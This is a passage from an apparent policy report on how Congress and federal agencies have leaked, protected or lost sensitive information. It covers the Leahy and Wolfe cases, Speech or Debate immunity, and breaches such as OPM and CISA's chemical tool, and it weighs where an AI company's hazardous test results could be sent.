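The next major case involved the Senate intelligence committee's investigation of the Iran-Contra affair, in which Reagan administration officials secretly sold arms to Iran and diverted some of the proceeds to rebels in Nicaragua. The committee voted in early January 1987 not to release its draft report, but several versions circulated, and Time reported that Durenberger had passed the findings to Reagan. Patrick Leahy, a Vermont Democrat and the committee's vice chairman, let an NBC reporter look at a draft. The committee traced that leak to him, and he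 had to give up his committee seat in 1987, as StrategyPage's *Intelligence* (2006) recounts.

Leahy showed the reporter a draft of a report that the committee later issued in unclassified form. His offense was disclosing confidential committee business, so his case is more relevant to an unmarked AI company file than most intelligence leaks are. The Heritage Foundation's *Leaky Leahy Seeks Sensitive Info Again* accuses him of a much more serious leak, exposing a covert plan against Libya's leader, but the accusation comes from unnamed intelligence officials who spoke to a newspaper.

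The Senate created its security office that July, but the effort had begun in the previous Congress, so Leahy's conduct cannot be the whole explanation. The Congressional Research Service links the quarrels of the late 1980s to proposals to require members of Congress to obtain security clearances. Opponents objected that this would give executive investigators power over legislators, and Congress never adopted the idea.

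In 1995 Representative Robert Torricelli, a New Jersey Democrat on the House intelligence committee, revealed that a Guatemalan colonel on the CIA's payroll had links to the killings of an American and another American's spouse. Torricelli got the information from Richard Nuccio, the State Department official whose case prompted the Justice Department's 1996 opinion on access to secrets. According to StrategyPage, other CIA sources with troubled pasts then refused to cooperate because they feared exposure.

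In this case, an insider took a secret to one member without permission and the member made it public, as the executive branch's lawyers had feared could happen. The House had introduced its secrecy oath only that January, and the oath did not prevent the disclosure. Later that year, Deutch responded to the CIA's own failure by issuing guidelines meant to inform the intelligence committees of operational problems sooner.

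On June 19, 2002, the director of the National Security Agency told a closed session of the two intelligence committees about messages his agency had intercepted the day before the September 11 attacks. One referred to the next day as "zero hour," but the agency had not translated them until September 12. CNN reported the messages within hours. After Vice President Dick Cheney complained, the committees' leaders asked the FBI to investigate. The inquiry came to focus on Senator Shelby, who had called the Senate committee a "safe harbor" four years earlier. He denied being the source, and the Senate ethics committee took no action.

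Congress has also kept secrets for long periods. The George W. Bush administration told only eight congressional leaders about its warrantless surveillance of Americans' communications. Senator Jay Rockefeller raised his doubts in a private letter to Cheney in July 2003, and the program stayed secret until *The New York Times* revealed it in December 2005. Thomas Tamm, a Justice Department lawyer, later said he had been one of the newspaper's sources.

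Excluding Congress does not guarantee secrecy either. The Reagan administration hid the Iranian arms sales from the Senate intelligence committee for ten months, and the committee learned of them from the press.

### Why blame is hard to fix

A leaked story that appears just after a congressional briefing makes Congress look like the source. In 1988 *The Washington Post* reported that Reagan had approved covert action against Manuel Noriega, Panama's ruler. A White House aide said the leak proved that nobody could tell Congress anything. But the Senate intelligence committee's leaders from both parties said reporters had called them with questions before the briefing, and they accused the administration of setting them up. According to *Time*, the *Post*'s editors said they had found sources in both branches.

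Officials who accuse Congress of leaking have sometimes been the source of the leak themselves. In 1987 Oliver North, a White House aide at the center of the Iran-Contra affair, complained to Congress that its members had revealed how the United States caught the hijackers of the cruise ship *Achille Lauro*. *Newsweek* then disclosed that North had been a source for its story on the operation.

The same argument about timing came up again in June 2025, after the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites. News organizations reported a preliminary finding by the Defense Intelligence Agency that the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear program by only a few months, which contradicted President Trump's claim that they had destroyed the sites. The report had been posted to a classified computer system for sharing intelligence with Congress shortly before the stories appeared. The White House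 moved to restrict what agencies posted there.

Democrats in Congress replied that nobody had shown the leak came from Congress. They also objected that the law requires the executive branch to keep the intelligence committees "fully and currently informed." Their first point was fair, because officials in several agencies could also read the assessment and some of them may have disagreed with Trump's account, but Congress could still have been the source. Every member on the system stood to lose some information because of a leak whose source was unknown.

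A classified briefing on November 24, 2026, raised the same problem in a case involving the AI industry. It concerned Alice Huang, a former executive of Megaspeed, the Nvidia customer under investigation for possible export control violations. She had a relationship with Jensen Huang, and officials disagreed about whether she was a Chinese spy. Staff from both intelligence committees attended. By the next day, *The New York Times* and *The Wall Street Journal* had described the briefing, including what the agencies had and had not concluded about her.

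*US intelligence agencies reportedly brief Congress about Alice Huang* (Deutscher, 2026) lists representatives of the FBI, the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence among the participants. An aide might have talked to reporters to keep attention on Nvidia, or an agency official might have done so to correct earlier stories that overstated the evidence. People who were not in the room could also have heard about it from a supervisor or colleague that evening. Each explanation fits what the newspapers published. The *Times* had already reported on intelligence about Alice Huang almost four weeks earlier.

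According to Deutscher, the agencies left their most sensitive information out of the briefing, along with a classified memo on the relationship that the aides then requested. This precaution was effective because whoever spoke to the newspapers about the session could not have learned the withheld material there.

Engelberg reported that the FBI disliked leak inquiries because they rarely led to arrests and sometimes implicated senior officials. That may bias the record in the executive branch's favor, since a senior official who approves of a leak is unlikely to ask for it to be investigated.

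### A comparison by number of people with access

Far more people have access to secrets in the executive branch than in Congress, so the executive branch would leak more even if people in both were equally careful. One way to adjust for this is to divide each branch's share of attributed leaks by its share of the people with access. A result above 1 means that a branch accounts for more attributed leaks than its share of people with access would predict.

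*Plugging the Torrent of Secrets*, a 1986 Los Angeles Times article by a member of one of the intelligence committees, put the number of people with access to classified information at more than 4 million. The Director of National Intelligence counted about 4.2 million in 2019. Congress has 535 voting members. If each had two cleared personal aides, the normal limit according to the Congressional Research Service, members and aides would total 1,605. Committee aides and the Senate's extra allowances would add more, so 4,000 is a generous estimate for Congress, or about 0.1% of the total.

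Four leaks from the mid-1980s have an identified source. The administration dismissed two political appointees, one at the State Department and one at the Pentagon. A court convicted the Navy analyst Samuel Loring Morison of giving a classified photograph to a military magazine, and Leahy left his committee.

| | Share of the four leaks | Share of people with access | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congress | 25% | 0.1% | 250 |
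| Executive branch and its contractors | 75% | 99.9% | 0.75 |

Congress looks very bad on these figures almost entirely because of Leahy, whose document was a draft of an unclassified report. If the comparison covers only classified information, Congress's ratio falls from 250 to zero.

Using a larger set of leaks also changes Congress's ratio. The agencies reported 321 unauthorized disclosures in 1986 and 1987 combined. The ratio would have been about 3 if just one of these had come from Congress, and again zero if none had.

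The ratio also depends on which secrets are considered. *US Leak-Plugging Effort Turns Inward*, a news article from the same period, estimated that between 125,000 and 185,000 people had access to the most sensitive intelligence. Assuming 1,000 of them worked in Congress, its share would be about 0.65% at the midpoint of that range, and the same four leaks would give a ratio of about 39.

None of these figures account for how much opportunity people with access have to leak, which varies greatly by job. Senators talk to reporters every day, while a contractor who maintains a radar may hold a clearance for decades without meeting one. But Congress sees less of the most damaging material. Snider found that it did not routinely receive raw intelligence reports or the President's daily briefing, and that committees other than the intelligence panels heard little about how agencies obtained their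 information.

The ratio also gives every leak the same weight, whether it embarrasses a minister or exposes an informant. It includes only leakers who were caught, so it could understate Congress's share if Congress investigates its members less eagerly than agencies investigate their analysts, or the executive branch's share if agencies protect senior officials who speak to the press.

For someone deciding where to send a file, the risk that the file will leak matters more than the risk per person. Snider reports that each intelligence committee received about 5,000 intelligence publications in 1995, plus frequent briefings. Even a dozen leaks from one committee that year would have affected a small fraction of what it held. That is consistent with the agencies' good opinion of Congress, although much of the material went unread and many of the publications would not have interested a reporter.

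### How well the record applies to AI material

Snider's findings apply most directly to classified AI work that reaches the intelligence committees. An engineer who reports a failed model at the National Security Agency would deal with the same kind of cleared staff, secure offices and document registers that Snider studied. The committees also still have a reason to be careful, because an agency that distrusts them can share less with them. But his study is almost 30 years old, and the leaks of 2002 and 2026 both followed briefings to these committees.

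The record is a much weaker guide to how often unclassified material leaks, because it mostly concerns people who had signed nondisclosure agreements or sworn oaths and knew that leaking could be a crime. An aide on an ordinary committee who receives an AI company's test results by email may be under none of those constraints. Leahy's case suggests that even an experienced member of an intelligence committee may treat a document less strictly when it isn't classified, though one case can't show how common this is.

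One of Snider's examples more closely resembles a dispute over an AI company. In 1987, CIA analysts briefed Congress on Toshiba's sales of technology that made Soviet submarines quieter. After Japan punished the company, the analysts found signs of further violations and repeatedly briefed a small group of representatives who wanted American sanctions. The most damaging information reached the press, and newspapers profiled the main CIA briefer, whom some representatives called by his first name. Members who wanted to act against OpenAI or Nvidia would have a similar motive to publicize damaging evidence, and a whistleblower might get similar attention without wanting it.

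A committee is more likely to leak a company's embarrassing secrets than its hazardous details, because people usually leak to win an argument. An email showing that executives ignored a failed safety test would serve that purpose well. The exact prompts that made a model attack a power grid would add little to a news story, and a responsible editor would probably leave them out.

But counts of press leaks would miss some of the most dangerous disclosures. An aide might forward a working attack to a friend who understands software for an expert opinion, and the friend might pass it on. No article would appear, and since the file was never classified, no agency would report a breach. Leaked intelligence often does its harm when a foreign government reads the news, but a single private copy of an attack method could do harm if it reached someone willing to use it.

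The executive branch's reputation for leaking is also an imperfect guide to how it would handle information about AI. Many of the leaks that officials complained about came from people fighting over policy, such as White House aides and political appointees. A scientist who tests a model at CAISI has less reason to call a reporter than an official who wants to change the rules on that model. If an employee sends hazardous details to the testing center, the risk of a leak will depend heavily on whether they stay with the testers or circulate among policy staff at the Commerce Department and the White House.

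## Who can be punished for disclosing it

The penalties depend on who discloses the material and whether it is classified, and much less on how dangerous it is. Nobody could prosecute or sue a representative for reading a working cyberattack aloud on the House floor. A scientist at CAISSI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center, could go to prison for a year for emailing the same text to a friend. The representative's aide might lose his job for sending that email, but he would probably have committed no crime.

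### Members of Congress and the courts

Under the Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause, members of Congress "shall not be questioned in any other Place" for what they say in either house. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, said in *United States of America v. LaMonica McIver* (2026) that the clause exists mainly to keep the executive branch and hostile judges from intimidating legislators. It covers other legislative acts as well as speeches. Three Supreme Court decisions from the 1970s show where the protection ends.

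In June 1971 Senator Mike Gravel, an Alaska Democrat, called a night meeting of a subcommittee on public buildings. He read aloud from the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War, and put the rest in the subcommittee's record. He then arranged for a private publisher, Beacon Press, to print them. When a grand jury tried to question one of his aides, the Supreme Court held in *Gravel v. United States* (1972) that the Speech or Debate Clause protected both men for what they did at the meeting. The clause did not protect the arrangement with Beacon Press, because that was not part of the Senate's work. The grand jury could also ask where the papers came from if the answer bore on someone else's crime, so a senator's immunity would not protect an engineer who gave him a classified file.

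*Doe v. McMillan* (1973) concerned a House committee's report on schools in Washington, D.C., which included the absence records, test papers and disciplinary records of named children. Their parents sued. The Supreme Court held that the committee's members and staff were immune for gathering the material and for voting to publish it. But the officials who printed and distributed the report could be liable if they circulated it more widely than Congress's work required.

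In *Hutchinson v. Proxmire* (1979), a scientist sued Senator William Proxmire for ridiculing his research on aggression in monkeys as a waste of public money. The Supreme Court held that the Speech or Debate Clause protected a speech in the Senate but not the senator's newsletters and press releases, because informing the public was not part of the Senate's deliberations. The clause would therefore protect a senator who read an AI company's secret memo into the record, but not one who handed it to a reporter.

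The Westfall Act of 1988 now protects members of Congress from many of the lawsuits that *Hutchinson* allowed. It generally bars suits against individual federal employees, including members, for wrongs such as defamation that they commit within the scope of their jobs. In 2025 a judge dismissed a defamation suit over a House speech by Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican. He ruled that federal law barred such claims, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge throws out defamation suit against Nancy Mace after House floor accusations*. FITSNews (2025) reported that the protection also extends to press interviews and social media posts. An AI company that sued a member for posting its test results online might also lose.

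The Westfall Act does not apply to crimes, so prosecutors could in theory charge a member who gave classified information to a reporter. But as the Third Circuit notes, they cannot use evidence of a legislative act, so if the member learned the information at a closed hearing, they might struggle to prove how she got it.

Members of Congress are not immune for everything they do during oversight work. Prosecutors charged LaMonica McIver, a New Jersey Democrat, with forcibly interfering with federal officers during an inspection of an immigration detention center. In August 2026 the Third Circuit let two of the three charges proceed because they did not require her to answer for legislative acts. It told the trial judge to reconsider the third.

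### Recent cases on the floor

On February 10, 2026, Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, read six names to the House from files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The Justice Department had blacked out the names, and Khanna had found them the day before, when he and a Republican colleague examined the files at the department. According to the Congressional Record's *Decoding Epstein Files* (2026), he told the House that the department had since revealed them. CBS News' *Rep. Khanna names 6 men he says were redacted from Epstein files* reports that the department revealed the names the night before he spoke, so they were already public when he read them.

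The department later said that several of the men had no connection to Epstein and that the FBI had picked them at random for a lineup. The men could not have sued Khanna over the speech. A representative who misread an AI company's test records would have the same immunity for naming the wrong engineer on the House floor.

Senators have been more cautious with a classified legal opinion on military attacks against boats suspected of carrying drugs. The Freedom of the Press Foundation urged Senator Mark Kelly, who had read the administration's legal reasoning, to put it in the record as Gravel had done with the Pentagon Papers. According to the Congressional Record (2025), Senator Peter Welch of Vermont, who had also read the opinion, told the Senate on December 17, 2025, that he found it unconvincing. He said he could not discuss it because it was classified, although no court could have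 punished him for quoting it there.

Members have other reasons for restraint, including their own judgment about the danger and the wish to keep receiving secrets. Members leaving office have less to lose. The Intercept (2014) reported that within hours of Senator Mark Udall's defeat in 2014, activists were discussing how he might put the intelligence committee's report on CIA torture in the record. Members who lost their seats in November 2026 will be in a similar position until the new Congress begins in January.

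### Discipline by the House and Senate

The Constitution protects members from questioning in "any other Place," so their own chamber can still punish them, even for a speech. In 1811 the Senate censured Timothy Pickering of Massachusetts for reading confidential documents in open session. In 1844 it censured Benjamin Tappan of Ohio for giving a newspaper a secret presidential message about the annexation of Texas.

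The resolution that created the Senate intelligence committee, reprinted in the *United States Senate Manual*, requires the Senate's ethics committee to investigate unauthorized disclosures of the intelligence information that the resolution protects. If the ethics committee finds a significant breach by a senator, it must recommend a penalty such as censure, removal from a committee or expulsion. The House Ethics Committee has a similar role.

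Expulsion takes a two-thirds vote, and neither chamber appears ever to have expelled a member for a leak. A member is more likely to lose a committee seat, as Patrick Leahy did in 1987. The House ethics committee took no action against Robert Torricelli over his disclosure about Guatemala, and the Senate did not discipline Richard Shelby, who was also accused of a leak.

A procedural mistake can also defeat a case. In 1974 Representative Michael Harrington, a Massachusetts Democrat, read classified testimony about the CIA's operations in Chile and told others what it contained. The House ethics committee dropped a complaint against him the following year because the subcommittee that heard the testimony had not properly met in executive session. A complaint about an unmarked company file would be even weaker if the committee had never voted to close the meeting or protect the file.

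Politics also affects whether members will discipline a colleague for a disclosure. Those who want to embarrass an AI company may not want to discipline someone who has just done so. The threat of discipline is more credible when the disclosure angers both parties, as publishing a working method for attacking hospitals probably would.

### Congressional staff and the Wolfe case

Aides share a member's immunity when they help with legislative acts, but they have no immunity for a private leak. House aides with clearances have taken the secrecy oath, and Senate aides with clearances must sign nondisclosure agreements. Aides on the Senate intelligence committee must also promise under oath to follow the security rules of the Senate and the committee, and this promise binds them even after they leave.

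According to the Congressional Research Service, either chamber can reprimand an aide who breaks the security rules, revoke the aide's clearance or fire the aide. For an aide who specializes in defense or intelligence, losing a clearance may end a career even without a prosecution. A Senate aide also risks punishment for contempt.

An aide without a clearance may not have signed any of these agreements. A member can usually dismiss an aide who emails an unmarked AI test report to a friend, but is unlikely to do so if the aide leaked the report on the member's instructions.

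James Wolfe was the Senate intelligence committee's director of security for more than 28 years and managed the classified information it received. In 2017, FBI agents investigating how classified information had got into a news article asked Wolfe whether he had been in contact with reporters, and he lied. He had given one reporter unclassified but confidential information about a witness the committee had subpoenaed.

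A grand jury indicted Wolfe in June 2018 on three counts of making false statements to the FBI. He pleaded guilty to one in October, and the government agreed to drop the other two. Prosecutors never charged him with leaking or mishandling classified information, according to Michigan Public (2018). The false-statement charge carried a maximum of five years in prison, according to the Justice Department's *Former U.S. Senate Employee Pleads Guilty to False Statements Charge*. The government asked for two years, according to Courthouse News' *Senator Staffer Gets 2 Months for Lying to FBI*.

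Judge Ketanji Brown Jackson sentenced him to two months in prison. The Justice Department's *Former U.S. Senate Employee Sentenced to Prison Term on False Statements Charge* reports that she also imposed a $7,500 fine and four months of supervised release, with 20 hours of community service a month.

The case therefore doesn't show that an aide will go to prison for leaking. If Wolfe had told the FBI the truth about the subpoenaed witness, he might have lost his job without facing a criminal charge. This is discouraging for an AI engineer who testifies in private, because Wolfe disclosed the kind of information that could identify her to her employer.

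### How leak investigations can intimidate Congress

Leak investigations can also frighten aides who have done nothing wrong. *A Review of the Department of Justice's Issuance of Compulsory Process* (2024), by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, examined four investigations that began in 2017 after CNN, *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* published classified information. In two of them, prosecutors demanded the phone and email records of two members of Congress and 43 people who were congressional aides when the articles appeared. Almost all the demands were for records of whom a person contacted, not the contents of the messages.

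Both members were Democrats. Of the aides, 21 worked for Democrats, 20 worked for Republicans and two held nonpartisan jobs. The inspector general found no evidence that the career prosecutors had political or retaliatory motives. In most cases, the prosecutors demanded an aide's records simply because the aide had received the classified information shortly before it appeared in the press, so aides could become suspects after attending a briefing as part of their jobs.

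Prosecutors went further with one former committee aide, obtaining the contents of the aide's emails and demanding the spouse's phone and email records. The FBI and prosecutors eventually concluded that the aide had probably not leaked anything. The department charged nobody in the four investigations with unauthorized disclosure.

The department also obtained 40 court orders that barred phone and internet companies from revealing the demands. It renewed most of them, some for up to four years, and relied on general statements about the need for secrecy. Its policy did not require prosecutors to tell the judges that the records belonged to members or aides.

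Department rules required prosecutors to try other reasonable methods before demanding reporters' records, but did not require this for congressional records. Prosecutors therefore sought congressional records about three years before they sought the reporters' records.

The inspector general warned that demands for phone records based only on timing could discourage Congress from overseeing the executive branch. The records can also show that a member or aide has been in touch with a whistleblower. For example, an AI company engineer might call a committee aide about a failed military model. If the aide also attends a classified briefing on another subject and its contents later leak, investigators who demand the aide's phone records could find the engineer's number, even though the engineer had nothing to do with the leak.

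The searches led to one conviction, that of Wolfe. Prosecutors obtained his phone and email records in one of the same investigations, and the records showed extensive contact with a journalist, which led to the separate case against him. A ban on demanding such records would therefore make cases like his harder to bring, but prosecutors could look for stronger evidence than timing before demanding them.

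The Justice Department tightened its policy in 2023 and again in September 2024. Prosecutors now need approval from the department's Public Integrity Section before they demand congressional records from a phone or internet company, and they must alert the department's leaders. If a secrecy order would delay notice to a member of Congress or an aide, they must tell the judge. The department's inspector general also recommended that it consider requiring prosecutors to try other methods first.

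Members still worry about intimidation. In September 2026 Representative Jason Crow, a Colorado Democrat, described Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's sweeping leak investigation as part of an "effort to create fear." He also complained that Congress had received no information about the investigation, according to CBS News' *Rep. Jason Crow says Congress hasn't been briefed on Hegseth leak investigation* (2026).

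### Agency employees and company secrets

An agency employee and a congressional aide who disclose classified information face many of the same criminal laws. The Congressional Research Service explains that no single law bans every unauthorized disclosure. The main law, the Espionage Act, covers information about the national defense and generally carries up to ten years in prison. Disclosing secrets about codes or intercepted communications can also bring ten years, and someone with authorized access who deliberately exposes a covert agent can get fifteen. Passing defense secrets to a foreign government can bring life imprisonment or, in some circumstances, death.

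Besides prosecution, agencies can suspend or dismiss an employee, revoke a clearance and enforce nondisclosure agreements in court. In 2020 the government won a judgment of about $5.2 million against Edward Snowden, the former intelligence contractor who had leaked surveillance secrets, for giving speeches and publishing a book without the review his agreements required.

The branches differ most on unclassified company secrets. The Trade Secrets Act, 18 U.S.C. 1905, protects company secrets that agency employees learn through their work, including confidential information about a company's processes and operations. The maximum sentence is a year in prison, and a convicted employee must also lose the job. Prosecutors rarely use the law, but it gives agency scientists a clear reason to be careful.

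The act probably doesn't cover members of Congress or their aides. It applies to an "officer or employee of the United States or of any department or agency thereof." A member of Congress is not normally an "officer of the United States" in the constitutional sense. An aide could be called an "employee of the United States", but much of the act concerns information that companies give to departments and agencies, which suggests that Congress had the executive branch in mind. Even if a court applied the act to aides, the Speech or Debate Clause would protect their legislative acts.

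If OpenAI gave the same confidential attack log to CAISSI and to a Senate subcommittee, a CAISSI scientist who leaked it could be prosecuted under the Trade Secrets Act, but a Senate aide who leaked it probably could not. The scientist could give the log to a committee if a law authorized the disclosure.

An employee of the company faces a different risk. Federal law sets a prison term of up to ten years for stealing a trade secret for the economic benefit of anyone other than its owner, but an employee who only wants to report a danger should not meet the economic-benefit condition. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 also protects people from liability under trade secret law if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

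That protection does not specify whether members of Congress count as government officials, and it does not cover a report about a danger that breaks no law. It also does not stop an employer from firing the employee.

### What remains for unclassified hazardous detail

The table shows the main penalties for leaking each kind of material.

| Who leaks it | Classified information | An AI company's unclassified hazardous detail |
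|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress | Discipline by the chamber; prosecution is possible but difficult | Discipline, if the chamber's rules cover the material |
| Congressional aide | Prosecution, loss of clearance, dismissal | Mainly dismissal |
| CAISSI scientist | Prosecution, loss of clearance, dismissal | Dismissal and up to a year in prison, if the detail is confidential business information |
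| AI company employee | Prosecution, loss of clearance, dismissal | Dismissal or a lawsuit, with protection for some confidential reports |

Criminal law covers some unmarked material. If a model's answer about a warhead is Restricted Data, the Atomic Energy Act allows up to ten years in prison for disclosing it with reason to believe it will be used to injure the United States. Another federal law forbids spreading instructions for making weapons of mass destruction, but only if the person intends them to be used in a violent crime or knows that the recipient intends to use them for one. An aide who forwarded a biological weapon recipe to a curious friend would probably not break that law.

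The Espionage Act does not mention classification, so prosecutors could try to apply it to a method for attacking military computers that was not marked classified. However, courts have generally required that the government itself have closely held the information. Information from a company's test of its own model would rarely meet that requirement.

An employee who sends hazardous details to Congress therefore can't rely on fear of prosecution to keep them secret. A committee can partly make up for this by receiving the material in a properly closed session, limiting access to a few named aides, and having them sign a confidentiality promise that makes dismissal the penalty for breaking it. An aide who forwarded the file would then find it harder to argue that nobody had told him it was confidential.

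Congress could also extend the Trade Secrets Act to its own employees. That would remove much of the difference in how the law treats an aide and a CAISSI scientist, though it would still not cover dangerous information that is not a business secret. It would also give the Justice Department another reason to demand aides' phone records, which could make it easier to identify the person who gave Congress an AI company's information.

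## Break-ins and lost documents in Congress and the agencies

The threat of prosecution or dismissal may deter people from leaking, but it does not prevent break-ins or accidents. A foreign intelligence service can still get into a committee's email, and a physicist still lost a secret document on a train.

### The hydrogen bomb document

In January 1953, six pages on how to build a hydrogen bomb disappeared from a sleeper train to Washington. They came from the staff of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the nuclear program for both houses of Congress. The United States had tested its first hydrogen bomb design two months earlier, and no other country had one. The case is the closest precedent for a committee holding hazardous details from an AI company, because the pages described a method that worked. Wellerstein reconstructed the loss from FBI files in *John Wheeler’s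 H-bomb blues* (2019).

The committee's chief of staff, William Borden, suspected that the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency that made the country's nuclear weapons, had neglected or even sabotaged the hydrogen bomb program. To prove this, his staff compiled a 91-page history of the program and marked it Top Secret. The history combined secrets that officials normally kept separate so that few people would know all of them. One passage was so technical that Borden's aide John Walker asked a physicist, John Wheeler, to check it. Wheeler ran a hydrogen bomb project at Princeton and shared Borden's anger at the program's opponents.

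The extract Wheeler received was marked only Secret, so it could go by registered mail instead of with the armed guard required for a Top Secret document. It reached Princeton on January 5, and the next evening Wheeler took it with him on the train, planning to give the committee's staff his corrections in person. He read it in his berth and went to sleep with his suitcase wedged against the wall. In the morning he took the envelope into a toilet stall and forgot it there. He climbed onto a washstand to watch the next occupant through a grate, then rushed in and recovered the envelope. When he looked inside soon afterward, the extract was gone.

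FBI agents had the railroad car taken apart and asked track inspectors to search the line, but they never found the pages. They thought the extract had most likely been thrown out with the trash, though they couldn't rule out a spy. Wellerstein thinks theft is unlikely, because a thief would have had to leave behind a second classified document from the same envelope, and because Soviet intelligence agencies later boasted of their other atomic successes but never claimed to have taken the extract.

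The commission's officials told President Eisenhower that Congress had lost the secret of the hydrogen bomb. They had good reason to blame the committee's staff, who had put so many secrets in one document and sent out its most sensitive part under a lower marking. Borden had also refused to tell the commission about the loss, so its officials learned of it from the FBI two days later. Most of the committee's own members apparently didn't know the history existed. But Wheeler, who lost the pages, worked on the commission's own program and held one of its high-level clearances, and he admitted that he had not guarded the pages properly. The committee dismissed Borden, while the commission only reprimanded Wheeler, because its chairman considered him too valuable to lose.

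A committee that received a transcript of an AI model explaining how to make a dangerous virus might have the same problem as Walker, because its staff might be unable to judge whether the instructions were correct. It would be safer for an expert to come and read the transcript than for the committee to send it out. Wheeler knew within hours that his pages were missing, but the owner of an electronic file may never notice that someone has copied it, because the original stays in place.

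### Intrusions and lapses in Congress

The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates what bills would cost, confirmed on November 6, 2025, that hackers had broken into its systems. Bloomberg Government's *US Congressional Budget Office Systems Hacked, Probe Underway* (2025) reports that the office's network held private communications with lawmakers and their aides, some of them about national security legislation. According to The Record's *Congressional Budget Office implementing new security controls following cyberattack*, the chairman of the House Budget Committee blamed a "complex foreign actor." SecurityWeek reported that the office did not confirm that the hackers were foreign. Nobody has said publicly that the network held classified files, but it could easily hold unclassified company material if an aide forwarded a company's test results to explain why a bill on AI was needed.

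Two months later the *Financial Times* reported that Salt Typhoon, a China-linked hacking group, had got into email systems used by House committee staff. Reuters' *China hacked email systems of US congressional committee staffers, FT reports* (2026) says those affected included aides on the China, foreign affairs, intelligence and armed services committees. Reuters could not verify the story, and a Chinese embassy spokesman called it unfounded speculation. According to ITPro's *Salt Typhoon attack on US congressional email system*, investigators found the intrusion in December 2025. Stanford FSI's *When Congress gets hacked* treats the breach as established but cites the same January news.

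House rules forbid staff to put classified information in ordinary email, so the intruders should have found none. But they could still have learned who wanted to report something to Congress. For example, an engineer may email an aide to request an appointment at the House intelligence committee's secure offices. Even if she mentions nothing classified, anyone reading the aide's email would learn her name and employer and that she has something to report.

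It is less clear whether hackers have also got into the Senate's systems. On August 26, 2026, the Justice Department (2026) named the Senate as one of the victims of a Chinese state-sponsored group called QTFY, along with NASA, the Federal Reserve and several executive departments. According to CTV News, the FBI affidavit behind the announcement describes three unnamed Energy Department laboratories and the National Institutes of Health as "victims," which implies successful break-ins, but describes the Senate and the Justice Department itself only as "targeted." The hacking lasted from 2018 into 2026.

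Members' phones are vulnerable too. Representative Don Bacon, a Nebraska Republican, said in June 2026 that operatives linked to the Russian government had compromised his account on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, four or five months earlier, according to Raw Story's *GOP lawmaker's encrypted messaging account hacked by Russia* (2026). Encryption hides messages from someone who intercepts them in transit, but not from someone who has taken over the sender's or recipient's account. Whistleblowers often use Signal, which is sensible for a first contact but not for storing a working cyberattack.

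The best-known security lapse in a congressional sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF) occurred on October 23, 2019, when about two dozen House Republicans deliberately walked into a closed-door deposition. Three committees were questioning Laura Cooper, a Defense Department official, for the impeachment inquiry into President Trump. Some of the Republicans brought electronic devices, according to PBS NewsHour's *Republicans disrupt closed-door impeachment deposition* (2019). Just Security's *GOP “Storming” of Secure Facility for Impeachment Proceedings* calls this a fundamental breach of security. Staff had to clear the room and sweep it for listening devices, according to SC Media's *GOP lawmakers storm SCIF during impeachment inquiry, breach security with cell phones*.

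According to The Washington Times (2019), the Republicans replied that Cooper's testimony was not classified. This answered only part of the complaint, because committees also discuss secrets in the room, and a compromised phone can record nearby conversations. Although nobody has shown that any information escaped, the incident illustrates that a secure room depends on its users' cooperation, and an aide guarding the door may find it hard to stop two dozen elected members.

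Foreign agents also try to buy information. According to a *New York Times* article that the House Select Committee on China (2026) republished, a man calling himself Chris Chen offered $10,000 or more to an aide on a House committee that studies threats from China. In return, he wanted regular phone calls about the committee's work. He made the offer in the winter of 2025–26. The executive branch has the same problem. The Justice Department has seized 13 web domains that suspected Chinese agents used to approach current and former holders of security clearances.

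### Intrusions and lapses in the agencies

In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management, an executive agency, disclosed the largest known theft of personal records from the government. Hackers, whom American officials linked to China, had taken background investigation records on 21.5 million people and the fingerprints of 5.6 million. The records included what applicants for clearances had written about their debts, drug use, mental health and foreign contacts. The hackers got into the agency's network with a contractor's login. The network was unclassified, even though a foreign intelligence service could use the files to find people to bribe or blackmail.

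In 2020, hackers working for Russia's foreign intelligence service hid malicious code in an update to network management software from SolarWinds, a Texas company. About 18,000 customers installed the update, and the hackers used it to break into a smaller number of them, including at least nine federal agencies. They read emails at several of those agencies, including part of the Commerce Department, which now houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). After months of intrusions, a private security company, FireEye, discovered them while investigating a breach of its own network. The agencies found no sign that the hackers had reached classified systems.

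The breach most relevant to AI companies involved the Chemical Security Assessment Tool. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) used it to collect information from chemical plants about which dangerous chemicals they held, where their security was weak and how they planned to protect their sites. CISA (2024) notified the companies that an intruder had been in the system from January 23 to 26, 2024, and might have seen this information. The system also held personal details of about 506,000 people whom the companies had submitted for vetting.

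The intruder got in through newly discovered flaws in remote-access equipment made by Ivanti. CISA had issued an emergency directive about those flaws to other agencies on January 19, four days before the intrusion began. CISA found no evidence that anyone had copied data, but the Department of Homeland Security acknowledged to Congress that CISA "cannot disprove access or exfiltration with a high degree of confidence," in a notice that Grassley (2025) attached to a letter demanding more answers. The system was too old to show clearly what the intruder had done. The personal data was encrypted. Copies of the encryption keys were in the same environment, but CISA believed the intruder could not have seen them.

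CISA also coordinates repairs to software flaws, so an AI company's employee might reasonably send it a description of a flaw that a model had found. The 2024 breach shows that even an agency with expertise in computer security can keep companies' sensitive information on a poorly monitored system, though it doesn't mean the employee shouldn't report the flaw.

In 2026 hackers broke into another of the department's systems, the Homeland Security Information Network, which federal, state and local officials use to share unclassified intelligence and plan security for major events. According to TechRadar's *Hackers breached DHS after alarms were twice ruled 'false positives'*, analysts twice dismissed warnings in May, which gave the intruders about three weeks before the department declared a breach on June 4. The hackers stole files of login credentials and deleted logs, and investigators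 could not say whether the intruders had copied anything else. Mark Warner, the Senate intelligence committee's vice chairman, said the information was "while not classified, ... highly sensitive" (*Senate Intel Vice Chair Warner Statement on Breach of DHS Information-Sharing Network*, 2026).

Agencies and their contractors have also exposed information by mistake. According to TechRepublic's *DHS Confirms Breach of Homeland Security Information Network* (2026), an incorrect setting on that network let thousands of unauthorized users see intelligence reports in 2023. In May 2026, a contractor working with CISA left credentials and internal files on a public code-sharing website, where a security researcher found them.

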